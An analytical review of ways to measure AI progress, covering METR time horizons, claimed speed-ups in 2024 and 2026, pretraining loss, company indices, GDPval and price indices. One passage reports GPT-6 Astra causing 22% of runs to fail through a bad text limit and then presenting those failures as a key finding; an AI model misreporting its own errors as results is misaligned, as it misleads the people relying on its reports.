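| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

METR therefore needed longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. These figures roughly fit the earlier ones, since at that rate a horizon of 16 hours in April would have grown to about 42 hours by September, when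 OpenAI announced Astra. But the 16 hours was a minimum, and the two estimates come from different sets of tasks.

### Which tasks and whose time

Almost all the tasks in the 2025 and January 2026 suites involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and a program can mark the results, so they share the selection bias of other automatically marked benchmarks. Real work more often involves other people, limited resources, changing circumstances and mistakes that are hard to undo.

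Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 such features, which they called "messiness". Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that the trend isn't limited to the tidiest tasks. However, even the messiest tasks were marked automatically, so the comparison can't show how fast models improve at work that no program can mark. METR later found that models performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

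The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of one of its code repositories to fix the same problems. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, a difference of four doublings, or more than two years of progress at the original rate. The models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer.

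Timing tasks with slower people doesn't change the measured pace if they are slower by the same factor on every task. If everyone took twice as long, all the horizons would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. The measured pace is wrong only if the error varies with task length. Suppose METR had average engineers do the short tasks and engineers who work twice as fast do the long ones. The long tasks would look half as long as they should, and the measured growth from short horizons to long ones would be one doubling too small.

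Something similar may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks. For models released in 2024, the horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark but every 143 days on METR's own tasks. The SWE-bench times were estimates for engineers who already knew the code. Kwa and colleagues found that the estimates for the easiest tasks were especially low compared with contractors' times. This would make early models look weaker than they were and progress look faster.

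*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports trusting the trend in time horizons more than the horizons themselves. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version. But an error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people for harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

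Failed attempts also complicate comparisons with people. Kwa and colleagues paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, but calculated a horizon of only about 1.5 hours for them. They think this figure is too low, partly because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore hasn't necessarily overtaken a professional engineer.

Timing people on very long tasks is expensive. With four people per task, sixteen 40-hour tasks would take more working time than all the attempts in the original study combined. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes a cheaper method, which estimates task difficulty from models' results and converts it into human time. This could extend the measure to benchmarks on which nobody has timed people. But human time is appealing partly because it doesn't depend on how models perform, and the converted times lose some of that independence.

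METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a single figure can't describe what AI can do in general.

In some fields, human time may be the wrong measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* notes that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and models' success on video-understanding tasks. It also cites a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor of success across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. If models are about as likely to complete a ten-minute task as a ten-hour one, a 50% horizon has little meaning.

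### Lewis's argument about human time

Lewis doubts that exponential growth in the horizon means exponential growth in ability, even on software tasks. On METR's suite, each gain of about six percentage points in a model's total score corresponds to a doubling of its horizon. If a model with a one-hour horizon scored 50%, later models scoring 56%, 62% and 68% would have horizons of about two, four and eight hours, so steady gains in score would appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

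This pattern isn't true by definition, because METR timed the people separately from the models. Lewis suggests that it comes from how people work. As tasks get harder, the time a person needs may grow exponentially:

$$T=10^{D-A}$$

Here *T* is the time taken, *D* is the difficulty of the task and *A* is the person's ability. One more unit of difficulty multiplies the time by ten, and one more unit of ability divides it by ten. The horizon therefore grows exponentially if the difficulty of the tasks models can handle rises at a steady rate. If it rises by 0.3 units each year, for example, the horizon doubles every year, because 10^0.3 is about 2.

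Research on people gives this some support. People's times on everything from reaction tests to untimed online exams tend to vary by multiples, and differences in ability seem to multiply or divide those times. Lewis might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer quickly, but Lewis wouldn't conclude that the student's mathematical ability was greater by the same factor.

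Comparing two leading models shows what happens if we treat ability as proportional to the horizon. Lewis uses horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. (METR estimated 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in January, but corrected a mistake in its calculations in March.) The table shows the gain in minutes and in doublings, starting from GPT-2's two seconds.

| Unit | GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
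|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 293 | 426 |
| Doublings | 13.1 | 1.3 |

The upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added more minutes to the length of tasks AI can complete than all earlier progress combined. Lewis finds this description absurd, since the two models came out only two and a half months apart. Measured in doublings of task length, the upgrade added about a tenth as much as the progress since GPT-2.

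Lewis acknowledges that the example is extreme. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and its horizon is very uncertain. On the 80% horizon, the upgrade was only 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But any steady exponential leads to the same difficulty. If a horizon doubles every six months, the gain in the latest seven months always exceeds the total gain before them.

Counting doublings avoids this result but doesn't guarantee that each doubling is an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the models' results and compared it with how long the tasks take humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty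 could level off again, or rise steeply, for tasks longer than those in the suite.

The same analysis estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons. METR's chart usually has a logarithmic axis, so it may be a good picture of ability as measured by success on these tasks. That fits Lewis's view that the exponential appears when we convert ability into hours.

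Lewis's formula also reflects a choice of scale. Difficulty has no agreed unit, so the time data alone aren't enough to establish that each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time a task takes. Lewis accepts that the numbers are consistent with either scale.

### The case for counting hours

One could reply that time is the right measure, however it relates to ability. Employers pay for labour by the hour. Someone deciding whether to give a model a week-long project needs to know whether it can finish, and doesn't need a theory of intelligence. Lewis considers whether our intuitions compress real differences in ability, much as our eyes compress differences in brightness. In that case, ability would be growing exponentially even though progress seems steady to us.

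Measuring tasks in human time also lets forecasters choose meaningful thresholds. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours, partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long. In 2025 they projected that models would reach this threshold between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, two more doublings are needed. That would take until spring 2027 at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or until late 2027 at the original doubling time of seven months. Both dates are earlier than the projected range, but they depend on the trend continuing for tasks much longer than most of those METR has timed.

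Cotra calls human time "the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive". In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. The next month, an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 made that forecast look too low. People can check a forecast like this without agreeing on how much more able the new model is.

A model's task horizon doesn't directly measure how much useful work it can do. Lewis notes that the horizon rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and 2026, while the effect of AI on software developers in METR's studies went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speed-up of about 20%. Those studies have many caveats, but taken at face value they imply that the developers' productivity with AI, relative to working without it, rose by a factor of only about 1.5. METR warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon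 can't necessarily do a professional's daily work, which depends on knowledge of the project, cooperation with colleagues and goals that no program can check.

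## Testing claims that AI progress sped up

Researchers have claimed that AI progress sped up in 2024 and again in 2026. In each case, several measures cover the same months but give different results, so we can check how much the speed-up depends on the measure.

### A bend in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the record ECI score from December 2021 to December 2025, using the 17 models that set a record. The best-fitting line with one bend had its bend on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. The 90% intervals are wide, at 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

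A bent line always fits the data at least as well as a straight one because its slope can change. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using two standard scores that penalise extra flexibility. When it resampled the data, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on one measure and about 80% on the other.

Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, but estimates of how much differ. Epoch AI found a 40% increase in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold speed-up. *METR Time Horizons*, which uses the suite METR revised in January 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, which is about twice as many doublings per year.

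Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fits each curve to earlier data and checks how well the curve predicts later data. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best on the ECI, time horizons and an index built only from mathematics tests. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. The speed-up remained when Epoch AI assumed a steady rise between releases, so more frequent releases don't explain it.

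The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. Models taking this test have five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused recent training on these conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, too little to detect a speed-up reliably.

A bend can appear by chance. Ho and colleagues, using an earlier version of the index, also dated one to April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of their twofold threshold. When they simulated steady progress, their method reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average. If we start with even odds that progress sped up, and assume the method never misses a real speed-up, a reported speed-up raises the probability to 1/(1 + 0.38), or about 72%, which is a good reason to investigate but weak proof.

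The date is also odd, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the bend. Part of the mismatch may come from fitting a connected line, which can't jump. Epoch AI updated its analysis in September 2026 and found trends of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The reasoning line starts about 4.7 points above the other and, if extended backwards, meets it in February 2024. The bend in a connected line has to fall between February and September, as April does.

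But the same data show that non-reasoning models had sped up too.

| Best non-reasoning model | Release date | ECI | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 11.1 |

GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points in either direction, and the model may have been unusually capable for its time, so the contrast is probably exaggerated. Still, a gain of 11 points in a year suggests that reasoning models weren't the only cause. Developers may have found other improvements, or the tests may have changed.

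### The case that the tests changed

Lewis favours the second possibility. In 2024, designers produced many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which suit reasoning models. A suite that shifts towards the fastest-improving skills will show a speed-up even if no skill is improving faster than before, as in the earlier example of an index that gained extra coding tests. Designers naturally write tests for abilities they hope or fear models have acquired, so this shift can happen without any cheating by developers.

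Lewis looked for signs of such a shift in the ECI's estimates. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 had about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, so their scores rose more sharply with ability. Without the index's mild penalty for extreme values, the newer benchmarks had about twice the discrimination.

The index adjusts for each test's discrimination when it converts scores into ability, so sharper tests create an apparent speed-up only if that adjustment is wrong. If the new tests were twice as sharp as the old ones but the index adjusted for a factor of only 1.5, it would overstate gains on the new tests by a third (2/1.5 ≈ 1.33). Correcting the error would reduce a speed-up of 1.85 times to about 1.4 times. This rough calculation leaves out the larger problem Lewis suspects, that the new tests measure a different mix of skills.

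The results for Epoch AI's other measures fit this explanation fairly well. WeirdML has fairly low discrimination and is a single benchmark, so there is no join between old and new tests, and its line doesn't bend. In the mathematics index, only MATH Level 5 dates from before 2024, and its discrimination is 30–40% lower than that of the newer tests. Lewis thinks this index bends less than the ECI, but admits this may be wishful thinking.

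Lewis finds that METR's suite also joins two sets of tasks, so the bend in time horizons may not be independent support for a real speed-up. The very short SWAA tasks make up roughly the easiest quarter of the suite, and the longer HCAST tasks make up most of the rest. Models' total scores began to climb faster at about 25%, which is where they moved from the SWAA tasks to the HCAST tasks.

There is a plausible reason why HCAST would discriminate more sharply. A long task is roughly a chain of small steps, all of which must succeed. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability

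$$P=p^n$$

Raising *p*, the success rate on single steps, from 90% to 95% raises success on ten-step tasks from 35% to 60%. Steady progress on single steps would therefore look faster once long tasks began to determine the score. The ECI and the time horizon might both show a speedup only because both switched to more sensitive tests at about the time reasoning models arrived.

Lewis describes this evidence as far from conclusive. The newer tests may be sharper, but the index may correct for that properly. Older tests may also seem less sharp than they are, because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the maximum on them. The 2024 dividing line was arbitrary, and Lewis had to search online for some of the benchmarks' release dates.

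### How to separate the explanations

Lewis did not run the most direct test, which is to recalculate the ECI from only the older or only the newer benchmarks. The table shows what we should expect from this and two similar tests.

| Re-analysis | If AI progress sped up | If the tests caused the bend |
|---|---|---|
| ECI from pre-2024 benchmarks only | The bend remains | The bend shrinks or disappears |
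| ECI with a constant share of reasoning tests | The bend remains | The bend shrinks or disappears |
| Time horizons from HCAST tasks only | The bend remains | The line is nearly straight |

If the bend remained, it would be strong evidence of a real speed-up, but its disappearance would be harder to interpret because using fewer benchmarks adds noise, which could hide a real change. Recent models also score near the ceiling on many old tests, while the earliest models fail almost all the HCAST tasks. Running models from 2022 and 2023 on more of the newer benchmarks would help by adding overlap without removing data.

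Ho and colleagues' checks don't establish whether the measured speed-up depends on which capabilities are counted. When they left out benchmarks at random, they reported the average pace of progress, not how much it sped up. In their simulations, all the benchmarks measured the same ability and became harder at a steady rate. Their 38% false-alarm rate therefore excludes false alarms caused by a changing mix of skills, and the true rate could be higher.

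Existing results for individual companies provide a partial test. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 bend came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025. Epoch AI's September scores support the later date for Anthropic, whose best score rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and then by about 21 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

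If the new tests had exaggerated everyone's progress, both companies should have appeared to speed up in 2024, though tests that favoured reasoning models could have helped OpenAI first. Anthropic's best score jumped by 7.5 points when it released its first reasoning model in February 2025, which fits either explanation. But its lasting change of pace came months later, which a 2024 shift in the tests doesn't explain. The comparison weakens Lewis's case but doesn't refute it, because the comparison covers only two companies and a few models.

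The speed-up might be real even if we proved that the mix of tests had changed. If difficult work depends more on reasoning than easy work does, a suite that gives reasoning more weight as models improve may be measuring the skills that matter. We would then have to decide which skills should count, and we couldn't settle that by re-analyzing the results.

### Pretraining loss, a yardstick that stays fixed

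For 2026, there is a measure that avoids changing suites altogether. Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, in which it learns from a huge collection of text. Researchers often report it as perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=e^{\text{loss}}$$

A lower perplexity means a model predicts text better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words.

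OpenAI published its own figures in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants developers to adopt perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, analysed results for 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same text, which OpenAI took from its own codebase and kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

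Lewis's explanation for 2024 can't account for this bend, because the text stayed the same. But the result still depends on which text was chosen. OpenAI's code is a narrow sample of what people write, and coding is a skill AI companies work especially hard to improve. If loss on ordinary prose had kept falling at 0.022 a year, a test set of half code and half prose would have shown a speed-up of about four times instead of seven. Later models may also have trained on more code that resembles OpenAI's, which would improve their predictions of this text more than their general abilities.

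Progress can appear to speed up because the starting rate was unusually low. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up around March 2026, using two years of accumulated research. To see how this could produce a bend, suppose that research steadily yields improvements worth 0.05 a year, but a company applies none of them for two years and then applies everything within six months. Its loss stays flat for two years, then drops by 0.125 in half a year, a rate of 0.25 a year. The models improve quickly during those six months, even though the research behind them never sped up. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim to know that it is true.

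Data from the following year would help distinguish a catch-up from a lasting change. After a catch-up, loss should fall more slowly again once the company has used its accumulated improvements. If research has become faster, the steep decline should continue for longer.

Loss also leaves out a major source of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI.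 Someone tracking only pretraining loss would have missed that gap, which represents about a year and a half of progress at the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year.

The two measures therefore conflict in both periods. The ECI began rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was falling slowly, and shows no comparable acceleration in 2026. According to Epoch AI's September update, the best reasoning models' scores had risen in a straight line since late 2024. In data from 1 September, Claude Fable 5 still held the record at 162.5 points, below the trend line's value of about 165. These scores show no sign of a speed-up, but the data end before GPT-6 Astra.

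Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note of 5 December that proposes an explanation for the disagreement. According to the note, the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, have stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss has not. The researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

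Lewis adds that even if all these measures agreed, a sevenfold change in how quickly loss falls wouldn't necessarily mean a sevenfold change in how quickly AI becomes more capable. Loss has a natural scale, but so does reaction time in people, and someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR estimated in its November assessment of Anthropic that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence included Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, says this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with public ones. Changes in the mix of benchmarks could alter this version's trend, as Lewis suspects happened to the public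 index in 2024.

The shape of the change is uncertain too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph without the smaller Sonnet models. The points also fit well with a sudden jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this alternative combines a jump with a smaller speed-up.

Telling such patterns apart can take years. In the following example, an index rose 10 points a year before the change.

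| Time since the change | Pace doubles | Jump of 5 points, then 1.5 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 | 12.5 |
| 1 year | 20 | 20 |
| 2 years | 40 | 35 |

The totals are identical after one year and differ by only five points after two. Fitting a connected line through the jump would overstate the speed-up, and a forecaster who mistook a lasting change for a jump would expect too little progress.

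nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's progress may have sped up simply because it started large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had done earlier. In that case, each company's pace would have roughly doubled once, and progress in the industry's best models would not have sped up twice. METR thinks that most of Anthropic's speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Both explanations predict a steeper line, so the measured pace alone can't show which is right.

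Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. The high score could also be the start of a speed-up, and scores from later models are needed to tell. The next month, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. This is consistent with a steady index, because AI could be contributing more while other sources of progress contribute less.

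The measures for 2026 can be compared as follows.

| Measure | Same test material throughout? | Latest result | Who holds the underlying tests or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ECI | No | Steady since late 2024 | Epoch AI and other benchmark publishers |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Yes | About 7 times as fast since February 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's internal index | Not public | About twice as fast | Anthropic |
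| Google DeepMind's internal index | Not public | Steady | Google DeepMind |

The companies may really be progressing at different rates, so these results needn't conflict. But differences in the measures could produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test all three companies' models, including older ones that show the earlier pace, on the same tasks and text.

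Outsiders have OpenAI's perplexity figures but not the private code behind them, and they can't rerun the test on prose or another company's software. METR saw Anthropic's internal data but, as dprkay notes, could share almost none of it. Lewis could examine the discrimination of the ECI's benchmarks because Epoch AI publishes its data and code, but outsiders can't yet run the same check on the companies' internal indices.

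## Samples of real work and quality-adjusted prices

In the measures discussed so far, test designers choose the tasks. Researchers can instead base the choice on economic activity, by testing models on work that people already do for pay or by tracking what buyers pay for a given level of ability. Wages and spending also supply weights, which Drexler's proposal to track capabilities lacked. But there are several reasonable ways to turn spending into weights, and they can give very different rates of progress.

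### Drawing tasks from the economy

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, shows how a sampling frame works. Its designers began with US economic statistics instead of a list of things that models find hard:

1. They took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP.
2. Within each sector, they kept up to five occupations with the highest total pay, considering only those in which most of the work isn't manual. This gave 44 occupations.
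3. They recruited experienced professionals from those occupations to write tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan.
4. They kept 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all.

In GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with that of a human expert in their own occupation, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. When GDPval appeared, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

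Because ties count as successes, a score of 50% doesn't mean a model is as good as the experts. If judges call 20% of the pairs ties and split the rest evenly, a model as good as the experts will score 60%.

A declared frame helps measure pace because designers can draw new tasks at random from the same population, and a model that hasn't improved should score about the same as before. Designers who instead replace old tests with ones just beyond the best model can hide a change in pace, as the earlier renewal example showed. GDPval falls short of random sampling because the professionals chose which of their tasks to write up, and probably favoured those they could describe fully in a set of instructions.

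The frame also makes it easy to see that GDPval excludes manual occupations, smaller sectors and unpaid work. Within the occupations it covers, it omits most interaction between people. A model gets full instructions and one attempt, whereas a lawyer may spend the first week of a case finding out what the client wants.

Even a good sampling frame doesn't determine how much weight each occupation should get. If every occupation gets 30 tasks, a small occupation counts as much as a large one. Suppose an economy has two occupations, one of which earns 90% of the pay, and a model succeeds at 80% of that occupation's tasks but only 20% of the other's. The model's score is 50% if the occupations count equally and 74% if they are weighted by pay.

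Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are unevenly spread. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, built a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields where it expects the best models to matter most, including chip design, biology, law and AI research. The firm deliberately left out government and real estate.

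This is a sensible choice for someone deciding whether the most expensive model is worth buying. It is riskier for measuring the pace of AI, because what counts depends on the designers' expectations. If they expect AI to transform chip design and leave out real estate, their benchmark can't show that the reverse happened. GDPval has the opposite weakness, since it is based on today's economy and gives no weight to jobs that don't exist yet.

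### Testing models on one organisation's work

Epoch AI drew its tasks from a much narrower pool, its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October 2026 round of tests in which six models tried 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague's work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of those standards on average. That doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job, because the standards they missed may be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

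Hong and colleagues say that all of these outputs would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted them. A model's value to an employer may therefore rise in steps even if its quality rises smoothly. If a model meets 65%, 80%, 95% and then 100% of the standards for a task in successive years, the employer can't hand over the task until the fourth year.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise the next month with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tied at the top of the ECI, Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The table also shows their results on SemiAnalysis's benchmark.

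| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Roughly tied | Roughly tied |
| Epoch AI's own work | 82% | 65% |
| SemiAnalysis's benchmark | 16.4% | 19.3% |

The two models rank in opposite orders on the two samples of real work. This may be partly because both models have safety filters that block some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that excludes those fields and consider either version defensible. A blocked task is a loss to a buyer, but it gives little evidence of what the model could do without the filter.

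Chance could also explain much of the 17-point gap. Suppose the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. With 11 tasks, as in October, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would be about 17 points either way, so a 17-point gap would be barely statistically significant. Human marking is too slow for much larger samples.

From October to November, the average for Anthropic's leading Fable model went from 65% to 82%, while the average for OpenAI's latest Astra model stayed at 65%. These changes measure a monthly pace only if the tasks and marking stayed the same, and Epoch AI does retire tasks. In October, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If a model averages 65% on 11 tasks, adding back a twelfth on which it scores 100% would raise its average to 68%.

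### From code to finished software

Another way to measure AI's effect on work is to count what people produce with it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It covered three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

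Demirer and colleagues matched each new user of AI tools with a similarly active developer in the same week of the previous year. Comparing users directly with non-users would be misleading, because many apparent non-users have AI tools that researchers can't see. They also ran the analysis on coding tools that don't use AI, to check that the method itself didn't produce the gains.

The next table shows developers' activity after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with what it would otherwise have been. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a shared project, and a release is a version that developers make available to users.

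| What is counted | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

An analyst could therefore report that AI had raised output by 30%, by 180% or more than seventeenfold for the same developers using the same tools. Earlier autocomplete tools show a similar pattern, raising lines of code by 228% but releases by only 10%.

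Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for extra reviewing. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong this effect is:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12X^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

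Here *Y* is finished software, *X* is code and *H* is human effort, and all three start at 1. The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If *H* stays the same, doubling *X* raises *Y* by 21%, and even an infinite *X* raises it by only 26%. Models could keep getting better at writing code for years with almost no effect on this measure, until they could also do the reviewing.

Releases aren't a perfect unit either, because each one counts once whether it fixes a spelling mistake or adds a year's worth of features. If AI tools lead developers to put more into each release, the 30% figure is too low.

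Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, to see whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

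### How a price index works

Economists can measure how much less people pay for the same thing instead of counting output. They do this with a price index, which combines many price changes into one number. Deciding how much each price should count is difficult when people change what they buy.

Suppose AI companies sell two services, drafting documents and diagnosing faults in machines. The price of a draft falls from 10 to 1, and the price of a diagnosis falls from 10 to 8. Before the price changes, customers buy 2 drafts and 8 diagnoses, so they spend 20% of their money on drafting and 80% on diagnosis. Afterward, they buy 168 drafts and 9 diagnoses, so they spend 70% on drafting and 30% on diagnosis.

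| Purchases | Cost at old prices | Cost at new prices | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: 2 drafts, 8 diagnoses | 100 | 66 | 0.66 |
| At the end: 168 drafts, 9 diagnoses | 1,770 | 240 | 0.14 |

Economists call an index based on the starting purchases a Laspeyres index and one based on the final purchases a Paasche index. If *s* is a service's share of spending and *r* is its new price divided by its old price, the two are

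$$L=\sum_i s_i^{\text{start}}r_i=0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.8=0.66$$

$$P=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^{\text{end}}/r_i}=\frac{1}{0.7/0.1+0.3/0.8}\approx0.14$$

Prices therefore fell by 34% for a customer who wants to keep buying the original services, or by 86% for one who makes today's purchases. Both figures are defensible. A common compromise is the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two price ratios, which is √(0.66 × 0.14), or about 0.30.

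The same choice arises when someone weights capabilities instead of prices. An ability that people began to use only once machines became good at it counts for little if the weights are fixed at the start. Using weights from the end tilts the measure toward whatever improved most, because people buy more of what has become cheap. This resembles hindsight bias, although the weights reflect what buyers did rather than a historian's opinion of what mattered.

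### The price of a given ability

AI services add a complication because the product keeps changing. Suppose a company sells a model for $10 per million tokens, the pieces of text by which AI companies usually charge. If a year later it still sells that model at $10 but also offers a much better one for the same price, customers can get more for their $10 even though no price has changed.

*The Price of Intelligence* compares two ways of dealing with this. A matched-model index follows the price of each model from month to month, so in this example it would show no change. A hedonic index uses a regression to separate the price of ability from the general movement of prices:

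$$\log p=\alpha+\beta\theta+\delta_t$$

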